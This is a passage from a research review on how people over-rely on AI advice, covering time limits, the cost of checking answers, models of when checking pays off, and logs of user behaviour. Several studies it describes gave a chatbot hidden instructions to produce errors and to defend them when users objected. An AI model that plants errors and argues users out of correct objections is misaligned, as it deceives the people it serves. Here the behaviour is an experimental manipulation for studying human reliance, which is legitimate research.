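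Shaw and Nave's experiments show that wrong advice makes many people do worse than they would alone, but not that those people had stopped judging the source. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people knew how accurate the system was and followed it less than they should have, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to surrender.

### The effect of the deadline, and of the model

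In both experiments, a deadline hurt people who worked alone, and a helpful chatbot offset some of the harm. When people had plenty of time, right advice still helped with the puzzles, but people writing essays for thirty minutes found more arguments alone than with the chatbot. This is because a correct answer can't be improved, while an essay can always gain another argument. Linear interpolation between the two essay time limits suggests that the chatbot stops helping at roughly eighteen or nineteen minutes, close to the twenty that people took in the pilot, but Zhi and colleagues tested no limits in between.

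Asking a chatbot also takes time. Many people who got access to one late in the ten-minute task hardly used it, and people with thirty seconds per puzzle consulted it slightly less than people without a limit. A deadline may therefore make people rely more on advice already on the screen but less on advice they have to ask for.

Both teams used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which limits their results in different ways. Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to control the errors, so a newer model could give the same wrong answers, and people might react much as they did then. But an assistant that fails half of these puzzles doesn't show how often current assistants mislead people, and users' expectations may also have changed.

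The essay results depend more on the model. A chatbot that supplies more of the valid arguments, or writes a better essay, could erase the disadvantage that Zhi and colleagues found when people had thirty minutes, though people might remember even less of the documents. The scores of people who worked alone would stay the same. Such results can date quickly. The model that Marcoccia and colleagues used, Step 3.5 Flash, failed nearly all of the film questions, but GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered all but the hardest correctly.

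## Task difficulty and the cost of checking an answer

The film questions that Marcoccia and colleagues set are hard to answer from memory but easy to check once someone has found the right scene, and newer models often answer them correctly. Whether these questions count as difficult depends on whether "difficulty" means how hard a question is to answer alone, how hard a proposed answer is to check, or how often the AI gets it wrong. Researchers often use one word for all three, although each affects overreliance differently.

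A large maze takes a long time to solve, but a person can quickly check a proposed route by tracing it with a finger. A mistake in a chatbot's summary can be easy to suspect but slow to confirm. How often the AI is wrong can be unrelated to how hard the task is or how long the answer takes to check. For example, multiplying two ten-digit numbers and checking the product are both slow by hand, but a calculator practically never gets the answer wrong.

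### How each kind of difficulty affects acceptance

When an AI gives a wrong answer, a person can end up with the same answer by copying it, by checking it and missing the mistake, or by working alone and making the same mistake. Let *c*, *k* and *s* be the shares of people who copy, check and work alone, which add up to 1. The share who accept the wrong answer is then

$$A = c + km + su,$$

where *m* is the share of checks that miss the mistake and *u* is the unaided error rate.

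A task that is harder to solve usually has a higher *u*, so acceptance rises even if everyone works as before. Harder tasks also make working alone less attractive. Whether people who would otherwise have worked alone check the AI's answer or copy it depends largely on how much time and effort checking takes. If checking is quick, a harder task may lead more people to check. If checking takes as long as solving, they have little reason not to copy. Longer checks also give people more chances to overlook the mistake, which raises *m*.

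*A* covers only the cases where the AI is wrong, so the AI's error rate does not appear in the formula. That rate still determines how many such cases there are. If people accept 40% of wrong answers on easy and hard tasks alike, and the AI errs on 5% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, they accept two wrong answers per hundred easy tasks and eight per hundred hard ones.

People's beliefs about the error rate also affect how much they check. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people selected job applicants with the help of an AI-based dashboard. Warning them about possible system errors made them check more, but reminding them of their responsibility for the decision did not. Those who checked more tended to choose better-suited applicants.

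### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, separately varied how hard a task was to solve and how hard an answer was to check. They argue that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they gain from it. They tested this in five experiments with 731 online workers.

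Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. Easy mazes had 10 squares on each side, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50. Six testers first tried the mazes alone. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and dropped any medium or hard maze that all six solved. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Participants practised with feedback, first alone and then with the AI, before doing the test mazes without feedback.

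Some participants saw only the exit the AI recommended. Others also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. A third group got the route as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace on the maze themselves.

The published estimates appear to be differences in log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The last column of the table converts them for a person who would otherwise accept half of the wrong answers.

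| Change | Estimated difference in acceptance (95% interval) | Acceptance falls from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| Easy maze instead of medium, exit only | −3.97 (−5.48 to −2.53) | 2% |
| Highlighted route added, easy maze | −0.16 (−2.17 to 1.68) | 46% |
| Highlighted route added, medium maze | −0.92 (−2.08 to 0.31) | 29% |
| Highlighted route added, hard maze | −1.74 (−2.76 to −0.89) | 15% |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions, medium maze | −1.63 (−2.78 to −0.56) | 16% |
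| Highlighted route instead of written directions, hard maze | −1.63 (−2.57 to −0.69) | 16% |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent, hard maze | −0.93 (−1.46 to −0.41) | 28% |

The large gap between easy and medium mazes is hard to interpret. The easy mazes were chosen so that people would rarely get them wrong alone, so they produced almost no accidental matches with the AI's wrong answer. In pilot tests across all difficulties, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. If their mistakes fell evenly on the three wrong exits, about 5.5% of their answers would match the AI's wrong one. A rise from 0.5% to 5.5% is about 2.4 in log-odds, so some of the estimated effect of difficulty could be ordinary error.

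The effect of the highlighted route is clearer, because people with and without it worked on equally hard mazes with an equally accurate AI, and only the effort needed to check the answer differed. The written directions described the same kind of route but, in an exploratory analysis, did no better than showing the exit alone at any level of difficulty. So people needed an easy way to use the information, in addition to having it on the screen.

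In another experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the errors still more obvious by turning the highlighted route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Each faced only three wrong answers, so the true rate of accepting them could be a few per cent, but the result suggests that people seldom follow an AI they can see is wrong.

The bonus experiment varied the reward for a correct answer. All 114 participants did some hard mazes for one cent per correct answer and others for fifty cents, and they accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. At the lower rate, they had therefore been accepting some errors they could have caught. Anyone can solve a maze with enough patience, which may explain why the bonus helped here when the large rewards in Nairobi mostly failed to improve reasoning.

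The last experiment measured how much people valued explanations that made the AI's answer easier to check. The 76 participants chose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and fewer credits for one that also had an explanation, and the lower offer changed according to their choices. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for written directions, a difference of roughly two cents.

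These results may not extend to reading and writing. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier tried a similar experiment with questions about Wikipedia articles, using one paragraph for the easy version and five for the hard one, with the relevant words highlighted. They stopped early because they saw no large effect. Many participants reported skimming the longer text or searching it for key words, so five paragraphs were probably not much harder than one. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for the theory still comes from a task chosen after another had failed to show a large effect.

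A deadline can leave too little time to use even a good explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians said they had no time to study explanations of predictions for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Such evidence would let them judge the tool's error rate once rather than check every prediction.

### When explanations allow checking

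Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) generalise from the mazes, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Most explanations in earlier experiments instead described how the AI had reached its answer, for example by marking the words or numbers that most influenced it.

The same kind of highlighting can be enough to check the answer to one question but not another. A reader can confirm where Albert Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source that names Ulm. But a few highlighted words of praise don't show that a film review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

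Fok and Weld compare the maze to a class of computer science problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to find but are quick to check. An example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points share a colour. Checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each connection once.

Even a quick check may answer only part of the question. A route that crosses a wall is wrong, but another route might reach the same exit. If the task is to find the nearest of several exits, a valid route to one doesn't show that this exit is the nearest. The second-best medicine in Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles posed the same problem.

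A person who finds an error in the AI's answer still has to do the original task. Fok and Weld imagine Avery, who classifies 80% of images correctly alone, and Blake, who classifies 50% correctly. Both use an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them recognise every correct answer. Neither accepts a wrong answer from the AI, but Avery ends up with 82% correct and Blake with 55%, because they must classify the other 90% of images themselves. Someone who rejects the AI's answer just before a deadline may have no time left to find a better one.

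To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies of explanations. In the five tasks where they judge that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people using the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so without explanations, when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. Whether an explanation allows checking is partly a matter of judgement and, as they acknowledge, a matter of degree.

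Such explanations are also hard to build. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports Vasconcelos's view that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task itself.

### Prescribing errors

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) found no effect of difficulty. In the experiment, 120 medical students prescribed medicines for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for them. Simple cases had three medicines and six pieces of relevant information, while complex ones had eight medicines and seventeen pieces. Some simple cases also included an interruption, in which the student had to calculate a dose before continuing.

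The software gave correct alerts in a third of the cases. In another third, it missed the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. In the rest, it gave no alerts, and the students knew it was not checking for errors. Lyell and colleagues told the students the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always consult the built-in drug reference.

| | Simple | Simple, interrupted | Complex |
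|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medicine missed, no alerts | 45.8% | 54.8% | 48.3% |
| Dangerous medicine missed, faulty alerts | 79.2% | 79.3% | 75.0% |
| Safe medicine left out, no alerts | 3.3% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| Safe medicine left out after a false alarm | 69.2% | 59.5% | 64.2% |

Faulty alerts greatly increased students' errors, and neither complexity nor interruptions significantly changed the size of this effect. If anything, the effect was smaller in complex cases. False alarms increased errors by 66 points in simple cases and 52 points in complex ones, compared with having no alerts.

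This contradicts the maze experiments less directly than it seems to. The extra information barely made the dangerous medicine more difficult to spot, since students without alerts missed it almost as often in simple cases as in complex ones. It did not make false alarms much harder to check either. The alert named one medicine and linked to the drug reference, so a student could look up that medicine without reading about the other seven.

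Missed errors are harder to reconcile with the theory that people check less when checking takes more effort. When no alert appears, a careful student has to look up every medicine, and eight take longer than three. Yet students with faulty alerts missed no more errors in the longer lists. Perhaps most had stopped looking for errors that the software had not flagged, so a longer list could not make them check less. There was also limited room for an increase, since they missed 79% of errors even in simple cases.

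The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Each student did one case of each kind, and Lyell and colleagues chose the sample size to detect differences of 25 percentage points or more between faulty alerts and no alerts. The interruption appeared only when a student opened the drug information, so the analysis of interruptions left out students who never looked anything up in those cases.

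Lyell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed a wrong recommendation. Making information easier to reach would not help them. In the formula, their problem is a high *m*, the share of checks that miss the mistake, rather than a low *k*.

### More complicated trips

Studies disagree partly because "complexity" can mean different things. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, reviewed 127 experiments on decisions with AI and found that few had considered complexity. They distinguish the number of pieces of information in a task, the number of steps, and how much either changes during the task. In some earlier experiments, people given more information made worse decisions or noticed fewer AI errors, but in another, which asked people to find a suitable house, the amount of information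 made no difference to performance.

In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) then ran their own experiment, asking 258 people to choose the best route for a trip given four, eight or twelve considerations, such as traffic and weather. Participants chose alone, saw an AI's recommendation and chose again. The AI was right on two of their three trips. Salimzadeh's thesis, *Living in the Age of AI* (2024), gives the detailed results.

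| | 4 considerations | 8 considerations | 12 considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 79% | 58% | 61% |
| Final answers matching the AI's | 62% | 54% | 55% |
| Disagreements in which people switched | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | 22% | 33% | 43% |
| Right first answers kept against wrong advice | 64% | 34% | 38% |

People with more to consider were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it differed from their own, whether the AI was right or wrong. The overall share of answers that matched the AI's did not change significantly, presumably because people's initial answers also differed from the AI's more often. Their trust in the AI, measured by questionnaire, did not change either.

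Salimzadeh and colleagues conclude that people relied on the AI less appropriately when trips were more complex. But copying every recommendation would have given 67% correct answers, more than people achieved on trips with eight or twelve considerations and fewer than they achieved with four. On the harder trips, people gave up more of their right answers but would still have done better by following the AI more often. The last row of the table is also uncertain, because each person received only one wrong recommendation and so had at most one chance to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong.

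In the experiment, tasks that were harder to solve were also harder to check, because verifying a route requires going through the same twelve considerations as choosing one. In the most complex condition, people typically decided within about twenty seconds of seeing the advice. They may have judged a second look not worth the effort, but the experiment cannot show whether the difficulty of solving or the difficulty of checking mattered.

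Greater task complexity doesn't always make people agree with an AI more. In *When in Doubt!*, 256 people made decisions in pairs with an AI's help, and complex tasks led to lower accuracy and more disagreement with the AI.

### Chatbot answers that are cheap or costly to check

Experiments with language models have seldom deliberately varied the effort needed to check an answer, but their tasks differ in it. The puzzles that Shaw and Nave used are among the easiest to check, yet people who consulted the chatbot usually accepted its wrong answers. This counts against the view that people copy answers because checking takes too much effort. However, an easy check helps only people who think of making it, and they have little reason to check a wrong answer that already feels right.

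Jones and colleagues used questions that were much harder to check. Only Shaw and Nave's participants had a quick way to test the answer, so similar acceptance rates in the two experiments would mean different things.

Being able to question the AI may make its answers easier to check. Among the studies that Fok and Weld list, people who could question a language model about long texts outperformed both the AI and people working alone, while people who received a fixed written argument about a long document did not. But Fok and Weld warn that interactive explanations often take more time and effort, so a deadline could remove much of the benefit.

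### Comparing easy and hard tasks

Even a correctly measured rise in accepted errors does not show where reliance does the most damage. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) reports a computer simulation in which 400 artificial agents repeatedly solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. The overreliance score was highest when a poor AI helped with hard tasks (0.28, compared with 0.12 for a good AI). But the agents' loss, measured against the best choice available to them, was highest when a good AI helped with hard tasks (0.44, compared with 0.17 for a poor one). Agents with the poor AI had less to lose by relying on it because they would have done badly alone too. These numbers depend on the rules that Biswas gave the agents.

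Acceptance rates can also be equal on two tasks even when people copy the AI more often on one of them. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that on an easy task, 40% of people copy the AI's wrong answer and the other 60% work alone and never make that mistake. On a hard task, only 20% copy, but a quarter of the 80% who work alone make the same mistake as the AI. The acceptance rate is 40% on both tasks, although people copy twice as often on the easy one. A no-AI arm would show the difference, because the unaided error rate would be zero on the easy task and 25% on the hard one.

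A no-AI arm would not show whether one task's answers take more effort to check than another's. If two groups do equally hard tasks and 20% of each group copies a wrong answer, the excess adoption is the same, even if checking takes ten seconds on one task and ten minutes on the other. To compare the groups' willingness to check, a researcher would also have to measure how long a check takes and how often it finds the error.

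## When accepting an unchecked answer is a good use of time

How long a check takes and how often it finds an error also determine whether it is worth doing. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the chance that a check catches an error in time to fix it, *L* the loss from an error, *t* the checking time in minutes and *w* the value of a minute. Someone who accepts the answer unchecked expects to lose *eL*. Someone who checks it spends *wt* and still expects to lose *e*(1 − *d*)*L* from the errors that the check misses. Checking is therefore worthwhile if

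$$e \times d \times L > w \times t.$$

Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time and a three-minute check catches half of its errors. Setting *w* to 1 means counting losses in ordinary minutes. If an error takes 20 minutes to fix later, checking saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1 minute, which is less than the 3 minutes it takes, so the person should skip it. If an error takes 200 minutes to fix, checking saves an average of 10 minutes and the person should do it. Checking breaks even when an error takes 60 minutes to fix.

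A deadline raises *w*, because a minute spent on one answer can't go to other work that is due. If *w* rises to 4, the three-minute check counts as 12 minutes, and skipping it is right even when an error loses 200 minutes. A shorter check may still make sense. If one minute of checking catches a quarter of the errors, it counts as 4 minutes and saves 5. But a time limit doesn't raise *w* for someone who will finish early and has no use for the spare time.

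Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a check should last. The model assumes that the chance of still having missed an error falls exponentially as the check goes on, and that finding an error takes κ minutes on average. If *L* is the extra cost of an error that slips through, compared with fixing it immediately, the best checking time is

$$t^* = \kappa \ln\frac{e}{e^\dagger}, \qquad \text{where } e^\dagger = \frac{w\kappa}{L}.$$

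Lijo counts all minutes equally, so *w* is 1 in the original. Checking isn't worthwhile when the AI's error rate is below *e*†. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes and *L* is 590, which makes *e*† about 0.85%. The best check takes about 12 minutes and misses 8.5% of the errors when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but takes 50 seconds and misses 85% of them when the AI is wrong 1% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of the finished work contains an error.

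A person who responds perfectly to a better AI may therefore accept ten times the share of its wrong answers, which most experimenters would record as a large rise in overreliance. A deadline that doubles *w* also raises acceptance. With the less accurate AI, it shortens the best check to about nine minutes and doubles the share of errors accepted to 17%. These figures depend on the assumption about how quickly people find errors, but they show that acceptance can rise substantially without anyone misjudging the AI.

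People can follow the rule only if they know roughly how often the AI is wrong. In Lijo's example, someone who thinks the less accurate AI errs 1% of the time, when it really errs 10% of the time, saves about 12 minutes per task but loses about 46 to the additional errors. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes. Someone who has never checked the AI's work has little basis for deciding that checking is unnecessary. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.85%, they would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

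### What the rule leaves out

A check can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Fok and Weld point out that an AI may give the right answer with a faulty explanation, and a person who notices the fault may reject the answer too. If people who check a right answer replace it with a wrong one with probability *f*, the gain from checking falls to [*ed* − (1 − *e*)*f*]*L*. In the example with a loss of 200 minutes, an *f* of just 5% reduces the gain from 10 minutes to 1, which is less than the three minutes the check takes. Such a small *f* has a large effect because the AI gives nine right answers for every wrong one.

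The rule also leaves out how checking one answer affects later ones. A student who checks a calculation and finds no mistake has still practised the method and learned something about the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure in a single instance, from overdependence, a lasting habit of using AI in place of one's own judgement. They accept that losing speed at mental arithmetic may matter little, because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. But they worry that language models could weaken broader abilities, such as critical reasoning, while still making mistakes. People who lose those abilities also become worse at checking, so skipping checks now can make later checks less effective.

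Finally, *L* depends on whose losses count. If an employee loses 20 minutes to an error and the employer loses 200, the employee does better by skipping the three-minute check, although the employer would want it done. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict with a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI and how much effort to spend verifying the result.

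In one illustration, a worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and an AI at 65%. Succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. If the task takes the worker 2 units of effort by hand, handing it over unchecked saves those 2 units and loses 1.4 through the lower success rate, so a worker who judges the AI correctly still gains 0.6. The employer loses 2.6 through the lower success rate and saves only 0.6, because it bears 30% of the burden of effort, which leaves it with a net loss of 2.

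In this example, workers who are good at finding errors would do even better by checking, so the unchecked work comes from those who are bad at it. Huang and colleagues also show that a small difference in ability can make a worker switch abruptly from doing a task themselves to delegating it unchecked. A deadline could presumably have the same effect by making effort harder to spare. A small change in incentives would then cause a sudden rise in accepted errors, with no change in what workers believe about the AI.

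### A benchmark for using advice well

Guo and colleagues provide a way to measure how far people fall short of the best use of an AI's advice. In an invented example, an insurance clerk and an AI disagree about whether to pay each of 100 claims. Half of the claims are routine, and the other half depend on an exception in the policy. The AI is right on 80% of the routine claims and 30% of the exceptions. The clerk follows the AI on 40 routine claims and 30 exceptions, but can't tell within each type when the AI is right.

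| Policy | Routine claims right (of 50) | Exceptions right (of 50) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep own decision | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Always follow the AI | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Follow the AI only on routine claims | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| Best way to follow the AI on 70 claims | 40 | 27 | 67 |
| What the clerk did | 34 | 23 | 57 |

Guo and colleagues call the better of the first two totals, 55, the rational baseline. The rational benchmark is 75, the most a decision-maker could expect to get right by perfectly using the information about each claim. The clerk got 57 right, 18 fewer than the benchmark. Of these 18, 8 are reliance loss (75 − 67), because the clerk followed the AI on 70 claims instead of 50. The other 10 are discrimination loss (67 − 57), because the clerk followed it on the wrong claims. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which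 is 20 here, so the reliance loss is 40% and the discrimination loss is 50%.

Even the perfect decision-maker, who follows the AI only on routine claims, accepts 10 of its 45 wrong answers, or 22%. An acceptance score of zero would be a sign of poor decisions, because it would require rejecting good advice that looked the same as the bad advice.

In the LSAT experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, most of the loss was discrimination loss. In a second experiment they reanalysed, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark barely exceeded the baseline, and people could hardly have done better than by copying it. In a third, on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, asking participants to answer before they saw the AI's answer reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss. The benchmarks are somewhat too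 high because the researchers worked out the best decisions using the same data on which they scored them, but a more cautious method led to the same conclusions.

The benchmark does not count the time it takes to use the information. Suppose the clerk needs a minute to find out whether a claim involves an exception. Reading all 100 policies would take 100 minutes and produce 20 more correct decisions than always following the AI, or one for every five minutes of reading. If a correct decision is worth less than five minutes of the clerk's time, the clerk should follow the AI every time. Guo and colleagues' method would then record a reliance loss of 100%, the whole gap between baseline and benchmark, even though the clerk had made the best use of the time.

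Psychologists use the term resource rationality for making the best use of limited time and mental capacity. A resource-rational clerk may give worse answers than someone with unlimited time and still be following the best available policy. Guo and colleagues' method could account for this if its payoffs included time, but in their reanalyses they score only the answers.

### Is efficient acceptance a form of overreliance?

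If a clerk has good reason to follow the AI on every claim and one decision turns out wrong, many researchers would count that as overreliance. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance because it is judged by whether the AI was right. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which treats following the AI as appropriate when people can expect it to do better than they would.

Fok and Weld's strongest argument is that grading reliance by its outcome can lead to opposite judgments of identical decisions. Suppose two loan applications contain the same information, and a bank officer accepts the AI's prediction that both borrowers will repay. One repays and the other defaults. Graded by outcome, the officer relied appropriately on the first prediction and overrelied on the second, despite having no way to tell the two cases apart. Fok and Weld also describe a person who is right 60% of the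 time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. When unsure, the person should follow the AI, even though it will occasionally be wrong. Calling that overreliance would encourage a worse policy.

The best argument for counting every accepted error as overreliance is that these errors can harm people other than the user. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six citations that a language model had invented. Such a brief does no less harm to the client if the lawyers were busy. Ibrahim and colleagues also warn that many organisations may use the same AI, so one flaw can cause failures in all of them at once. The combined damage is large even though each user might reasonably ignore a rare error.

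Judging people only against the best policy available to them also takes their constraints for granted. If an employer allowed only one minute per claim, too little time to check anything, every accepted error would count as reasonable, and the records would show no overreliance even as errors increased. Counting accepted errors avoids this problem. It also requires only the answers, whereas the checking rule requires estimates of *e*, *d*, *L* and *w*, and someone who chooses those estimates afterwards can justify almost any decision.

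Ibrahim and colleagues' account fits neither view perfectly. They define overreliance to include accepting incorrect outputs, but describe it as typically unintentional and a result of misaligned trust or expectations. Their definition would cover a clerk who knows the AI's error rate, deliberately skips a check, and accepts a wrong answer, even though the clerk acted intentionally and with accurate expectations.

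A hospital that wants to know how many patients an AI could harm should count every accepted error. When it decides whether to retrain its staff, it should ask whether they departed from a sensible policy, with harm to patients included in *L*. Fok and Weld are more convincing about how to judge the person, but their view doesn't show that people who save time do so sensibly. In the alien puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues, the timer raised both overreliance and the benefit of the AI, so deferring to the AI may have been a good choice for many people. Whether people generally choose well depends on how accurately they judge the time they will save.

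### Predicted and actual savings

The time someone takes to finish a task can be a misleading measure of how much time they saved. Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive an AI-written brief with two wrong figures. One checks the brief, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the brief, accepts it without checking and finishes in 6. Whether the second analyst saved 28 minutes depends on the later consequences of the two wrong figures, which may fall on someone else.

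Lijo also discusses an experiment in which consultants with an AI worked faster on a task beyond the AI's abilities, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than consultants without one. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have sensibly skipped the checks because a mistake in an experiment mattered little to them. Lijo notes that the published results don't show which explanation is correct.

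*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the time savings directly in three studies with 2,691 American participants. The 24 tasks, an easy and a more difficult version of each of 12 kinds, included adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist and writing a product review. Even the difficult ones took less than five minutes.

In the first study, 498 people could choose whether to ask a chatbot for help with each of four tasks. They used it on 47% of the tasks, although people in a separate group said they would prefer to use AI on only 33%. On easy tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. More than a fifth of participants asked the chatbot what day it would be two days after Monday. Because the stated preferences came from people who didn't do the tasks, the gap between preference and use doesn't quite show that people underestimate their own use. The study also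 counted a single prompt as using AI, even if someone sent it out of curiosity or to confirm an answer they already had.

The second study compared 600 people's predictions with the results of 1,001 people whom Yu and colleagues randomly assigned to work alone or with the chatbot. The two samples shared 307 people, so the total of 2,691 counts them twice. Participants also rated their effort on a seven-point scale.

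| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Actual time, easy tasks | 60.2 seconds | 70.2 seconds | −10.0 seconds |
| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People predicted accurately how long they would take alone but thought working with AI would take half as long as it did. The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant. On easy tasks, people were 10 seconds slower with AI, which implies they saved roughly 25 seconds on the difficult ones. AI made six tasks significantly faster, including writing a five-sentence product review, and five significantly slower, including naming the colour made by mixing white and black. People spent longer writing the prompt (49 seconds) than dealing with the reply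 (38 seconds).

The chatbot reduced effort, though by less than people expected, so using it may have been a good choice for someone who cared more about saving effort than time. Yu and colleagues also removed wrong and careless answers before comparing times, and these were about twice as common among people working alone (4.7% compared with 2.3%). The small time saving therefore doesn't reflect a possible gain in quality. The case against using AI is strongest on the easiest tasks, where using it took longer and there was little effort to save.

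In the third study, 592 people started by either doing two tasks with AI, doing two tasks alone or filling in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks with the option of using AI. Those who had just used AI chose it again on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. The people who had used AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Working alone first did not reduce AI use compared with filling in the questionnaire, so the difference came from having used AI.

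Yu and colleagues call this a carry-over effect and warn that it could create a cycle of growing reliance. But the experiment covers only a few minutes, and they acknowledge that simple inertia could explain the effect. One participant wrote, "I used AI because it was there." Participants also had no deadline, so the study does not show how people choose when they are in a hurry. Rushed people might be even more attracted to an imagined saving of 56 seconds, or they might notice sooner that typing a prompt takes longer than adding two numbers.

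### Impatience with tools that would help

People can also waste time by refusing help. Qiao, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025), in *To Use or Not to Use*, asked 508 people to colour pictures made of 225 numbered squares as quickly as possible. Participants coloured one picture by hand and another with a simulated AI tool, which took up to 210 seconds to fill in the squares and got up to 75% of them wrong. They had to correct every mistake before finishing, so the total time included the time spent fixing the tool's errors.

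Before a third picture, participants stated the longest delay and the highest error rate they would accept. Qiao and colleagues compared these answers with each person's break-even point. One participant took 180 seconds by hand and 50 seconds to correct the tool's mistakes, so should have been willing to wait up to 130 seconds. The participant would wait only 45 seconds, and so had to do the third picture by hand. Using the tool, which had a 60-second delay, would have saved about 70 seconds.

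People generally chose well when the tool was very fast and very accurate, or very slow and very inaccurate. Qiao and colleagues identify two exceptions. In the "gulf of impatience", too many people rejected a tool that was moderately slow and moderately inaccurate. In the "gulf of overreliance", too many accepted one that was fast but highly inaccurate, or accurate but very slow. "Overreliance" here means spending longer with a tool than the task would take by hand. This differs from its meaning in most studies of AI advice because nobody in the experiment could submit an uncorrected error.

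Participants knew the tool's delay and error rate, so ignorance cannot explain their choices. Two thirds said they had estimated how long each method would take, but they chose about as well as everyone else. Some cared about more than time. About a quarter mentioned enjoyment or effort, and several found waiting boring. Someone who would rather colour squares for three minutes than watch a blank screen for one isn't making a mistake, even though Qiao and colleagues' calculation counts that choice as one.

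The calculation also has the weakness of estimating each person's break-even error rate by assuming that correction time rises in proportion to the number of mistakes. People must search the whole picture even if it contains only a few mistakes, so the estimates will be wrong for error rates far from the one they experienced. This could exaggerate both gulfs. However, both also appeared when Qiao and colleagues held the error rate fixed and varied only the delay, a comparison that does not require this assumption.

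In both experiments, people misjudged how much time a tool would save, even on short, simple tasks. Yu and colleagues' participants overlooked the time needed to write a prompt, while many of Qiao and colleagues' participants turned down a tool that would have helped. In Yu and colleagues' third study, people who used AI and people who worked alone both explained their choice by saying that their way was faster, but those who chose AI took seven seconds longer on average. Wanting to save time may explain why someone used an AI or skipped a check, but it isn't evidence that they saved time.

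## What behaviour logs can and cannot show

People can be wrong about why they use an AI, so some researchers record what people do while they work. A log of clicks, scrolling and typing can show that someone pasted a chatbot's paragraph four seconds after it appeared, but not whether they trusted the chatbot, decided that checking wasn't worth the time, or panicked about the time limit. Two studies from 2026 use such logs to measure reliance under time limits, and they treat the time limit in opposite ways.

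### Five patterns in clicks and pastes

Liu and colleagues gave 77 people from two universities three tasks, each with a limit of fifteen minutes. Participants summarised an article about sneezing, planned a trip to Copenhagen with the option of using a search engine, and took a quiz in which they ranked fifteen items by how useful each would be to someone stranded on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot had hidden instructions to make errors and to defend them if anyone objected. For example, it might argue that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited.

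Liu and colleagues scored both the summary and trip tasks by the share of planted errors left in the final text. For the quiz, each participant ranked one scenario with the chatbot and the other without it. The score was how much further their ranking was from the experts' with the chatbot than without it.

A browser extension recorded mouse movements, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses longer than three seconds. Liu and colleagues cut the recordings into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used an algorithm to group windows with similar sequences of actions. They kept 54 of the 154 groups, mainly those whose overreliance scores also held in the test data. In 18 of the 54, overreliance was significantly higher or lower than in the rest of the data. The researchers then read typical sequences from the groups and described five patterns.

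| Pattern | Task | People with high overreliance | People with low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | 5–6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | 1–3 times a minute, sometimes with editing afterwards |
| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | Pattern absent | Scrolled through the task page, with pauses, within the first half-minute or so |
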